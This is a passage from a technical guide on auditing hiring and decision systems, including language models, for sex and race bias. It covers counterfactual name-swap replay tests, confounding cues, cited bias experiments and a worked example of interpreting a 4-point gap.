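The method misses any proxy that isn't on the list. In the census test, women's rate of favorable decisions was 7.8% of men's. Reversing every flagged decision raised this to 44.9%, still far below the four-fifths threshold. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features classified as merit, such as education and working hours, which are related to sex. The auditor has to decide before running the method whether those features are proxies or legitimate factors, and the output can't show whether that decision was right.

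### What altered names and text carry with them

Changing only the group signal is hard because names can also suggest a person's age, social class or country of origin. If every woman in a test is called Maria and every man is called Greg, the auditor can't tell an effect of sex from an effect of perceived ethnicity. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any one name, but it doesn't reduce the influence of associations that all the names in a group share.

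The rest of the text may contradict the new name. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), language models inferred applicants' ethnic or cultural group from résumés without names about 76% of the time. When the remaining clues were faint, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. Changing the name but keeping clues that conflict with it may weaken the measured effect.

The choice of clue can reverse the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared clues such as names, dialect and explicit statements of identity. A single kind of clue gave a different direction of bias from the majority in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender. The auditor should therefore change the signals that the deployed system actually receives, and report which ones.

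Removing contradictory clues creates another problem, because the edited applications then differ from the originals in more than the group signal. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, because a women's college or a historically Black college would have revealed the applicant's group. They also removed references to spouses and children. These changes made the group signal cleaner, but an auditor who needs the effect on the company's real decisions should run the test with and without them.

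### Experiments on language models in hiring

The April 2024 audit by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues was an early replay test on real applications. The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and drew each name from a set of twenty for that group. Language models rated the candidates from 1 to 5. To check that the applications conveyed the intended race and sex, the researchers also asked the models to identify both. The answers were usually more than 90% accurate.

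Most models favored women and rated Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than white ones. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interview transcripts, or made the job appear to be in a mostly white school district. As far as the researchers knew, the actual school district did not use such a system, so the experiment measured what these models would do, not what happened to any applicant.

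In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran reported a larger experiment with 40,726 requests to five current models. Each model judged applications for jobs, credit and urgent medical care by rating them, deciding yes or no, or ranking them four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

A null result is informative only if the experiment could have found an effect. To check this, the researchers added artificial disparities to some of the medical rankings. They estimated an added disparity of 0.50 standard deviations at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19, but couldn't distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. The experiment therefore gives good evidence against large effects of names in rankings, but weaker evidence against small ones.

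Being listed first helped a candidate by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect of a name, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the invented company's system ranks applicants in batches, the auditor has to rebuild each batch in its original order and change one applicant at a time. Showing the system several copies of the same résumé together would not work, because the models gave candidates equal ranks whenever their applications were identical or differed only in a hobby.

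The part of the experiment that tested reworded instructions was also confounded, because the Black names had landed on weaker applications. Applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than those with white names, but the effect of the rewording was close to zero after the researchers gave every application the same mix of names. An auditor who assigns the names to different résumés, instead of testing each résumé with both, can introduce the bias that the replay test should remove.

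Experiments can also reveal disparities that do not appear in ordinary records. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) used data from a study in which researchers sent fictitious résumés to real employers to test for age discrimination. A common remedy, resampling the training data so that each group has the same hiring rate, appeared to produce parity by the usual measures, but the experimental data showed that a disparity of about 10% remained.

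### Omitted features inside the scoring model

A replay test can still pick up the effect of a missing variable inside the scoring model, which Isley and colleagues suspected in their admissions models. Those models predict scores from an embedding, the list of numbers that summarizes an application. For a linear model of this kind, the researchers prove that the average difference between the male and female versions of an application is

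s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ + … + sₚαₚ

where each s is how far one number in the embedding moves when the application changes from female to male, and each α is the weight the model gives that number. The replay test finds a difference whenever the numbers that move also help predict the score.

Suppose admissions officers ignore sex and give 2 extra points for public service, which 60% of women and 40% of men have done. If the embedding captures sex but not public service, the best prediction scores women 0.4 points higher than men (2 × 0.20). Changing an application from female to male then lowers its predicted score by 0.4, even though the officers ignored sex. This difference is again impact times imbalance, but it now arises in the model's training data instead of the auditor's regression.

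The replay result is still correct, because the model does score the same application lower when it appears to come from a man. But the result doesn't show that the people who produced the training scores discriminated. Isley and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could explain why a well-known Amazon hiring tool penalized résumés containing the word "women's". Most accounts blame biased hiring records for that penalty.

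The right remedy depends on the cause of the bias, since correcting the training scores wouldn't help if they were fair to begin with. In the admissions data, averaging the predictions for the male and female versions removed the measured bias, but the resulting class had fewer women and weaker academic records than one chosen using the 396 criteria. The model based on those criteria showed almost no bias in the replay test.

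### What each method needs

| Method | Missing inputs | Original system | Information about group | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative control | Not needed | Not needed | Each applicant's group, and a control that the signal can't affect | Direct effect, as a warning only |
| Recovered sample | For a sample | Not needed | Each applicant's group | Either |
| Replay with the group signal changed | Complete applications for a sample | Needed | Where the signal appears | Direct effect |
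| Replay with proxies changed | Complete applications for a sample | Needed | Each applicant's group and a list of proxies | Part of the unjustified disparity |

The "original system" includes the model version, instructions, threshold and any other settings that affect the output. A newer model is a poor substitute, because an auditor who replays 2023 decisions on it could get the wrong sign for the gap. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models and found that GPT-3.5-turbo, the only one from 2023, favored white applicants by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. In the later models, the racial gap reversed, and the gap by sex reversed or disappeared.

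A model's settings can also affect its decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 24 configurations of 17 models on medical cases. None of the 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the share of responses giving the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. They recommend testing each deployed configuration and, where possible, using the same random seed for both versions of a case.

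If the vendor has retired the model but kept the inputs, the auditor can still recover a sample of them, because the log already contains the decisions. If the vendor has kept only the model, the auditor can run new applications through it and weight them to match the logged mix of jobs, experience and test scores. This estimates how the system treats the group signal, provided that the new résumés resemble the old ones in other ways that matter.

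An auditor who has neither the model nor the inputs can use only negative controls and the benchmark. Asking past applicants to send their résumés again may recover some text, but people update their résumés, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. The auditor can at least require the company to store complete inputs and a working copy of each model version from then on.

### A decision path for the 4-point gap

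Before collecting anything, the auditor and the company agree that 2 points is the smallest gap that matters. They also agree on a starting estimate for each target. For the direct effect, this is −4 points (a coefficient of −0.040). For the unjustified disparity, suppose they agree that the certificate and the match score are legitimate factors but that career breaks have no bearing on the job. The auditor then leaves career breaks out of the regression, which gives a starting estimate of −6 points.

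If the original system still exists, the auditor first replays the sample of 4,000 applications, since this doesn't require coding the text. The auditor then has people read the résumés, which is necessary anyway to estimate the unjustified disparity. The table shows how much different results would change each estimate, in points.

| Result | Direct effect | Unjustified disparity |
|---|---|---|
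| Replay finds −4 | Confirmed | Still −6, with the group signal accounting for 4 |
| Replay finds −1 | Shrinks to −1 | Still −6, with other text accounting for 3 |
| Replay finds 0 | Overturned | Still −6, with other text accounting for 4 |
| Recovered text explains none of the gap | Confirmed | Confirmed at −6 |
| Supervisory experience explains 3 points | Shrinks to −1 | Shrinks to between −3 and −6, depending on its value to the job |
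| Job-related facts explain 6 points | Overturned, at +2 | Overturned if the system weighs those facts correctly |

The fifth row gives a range because the system may give too much weight to supervisory experience. If the experience justifies the full 20-point advantage, the disparity is −3. If it justifies only 5 points, the legitimate part is 0.75 points (5 × 0.15) and the disparity is −5.25. Determining which figure is right requires evidence about job performance.

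What the auditor can report depends on the interval as well as the estimate. A replay result of −1 would have an interval of roughly −1.7 to −0.3, so the auditor could report a nonzero effect smaller than the agreed 2 points. The direct effect estimated from the recovered sample is also −1, but its interval of −2.6 to +0.6 includes both zero and −2. With only that result, the auditor should report that the gap has shrunk and that its remaining size is uncertain.

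The two methods should agree on the direct effect within their margins of error. If the replay test gives −1 and the recovered sample still gives −4, the readers have probably missed something in the text. If the replay test gives −4 and the recovered sample gives −1, the readers may have recorded a close proxy for sex, such as membership in a women's society, so that adjusting for it removed part of the effect.
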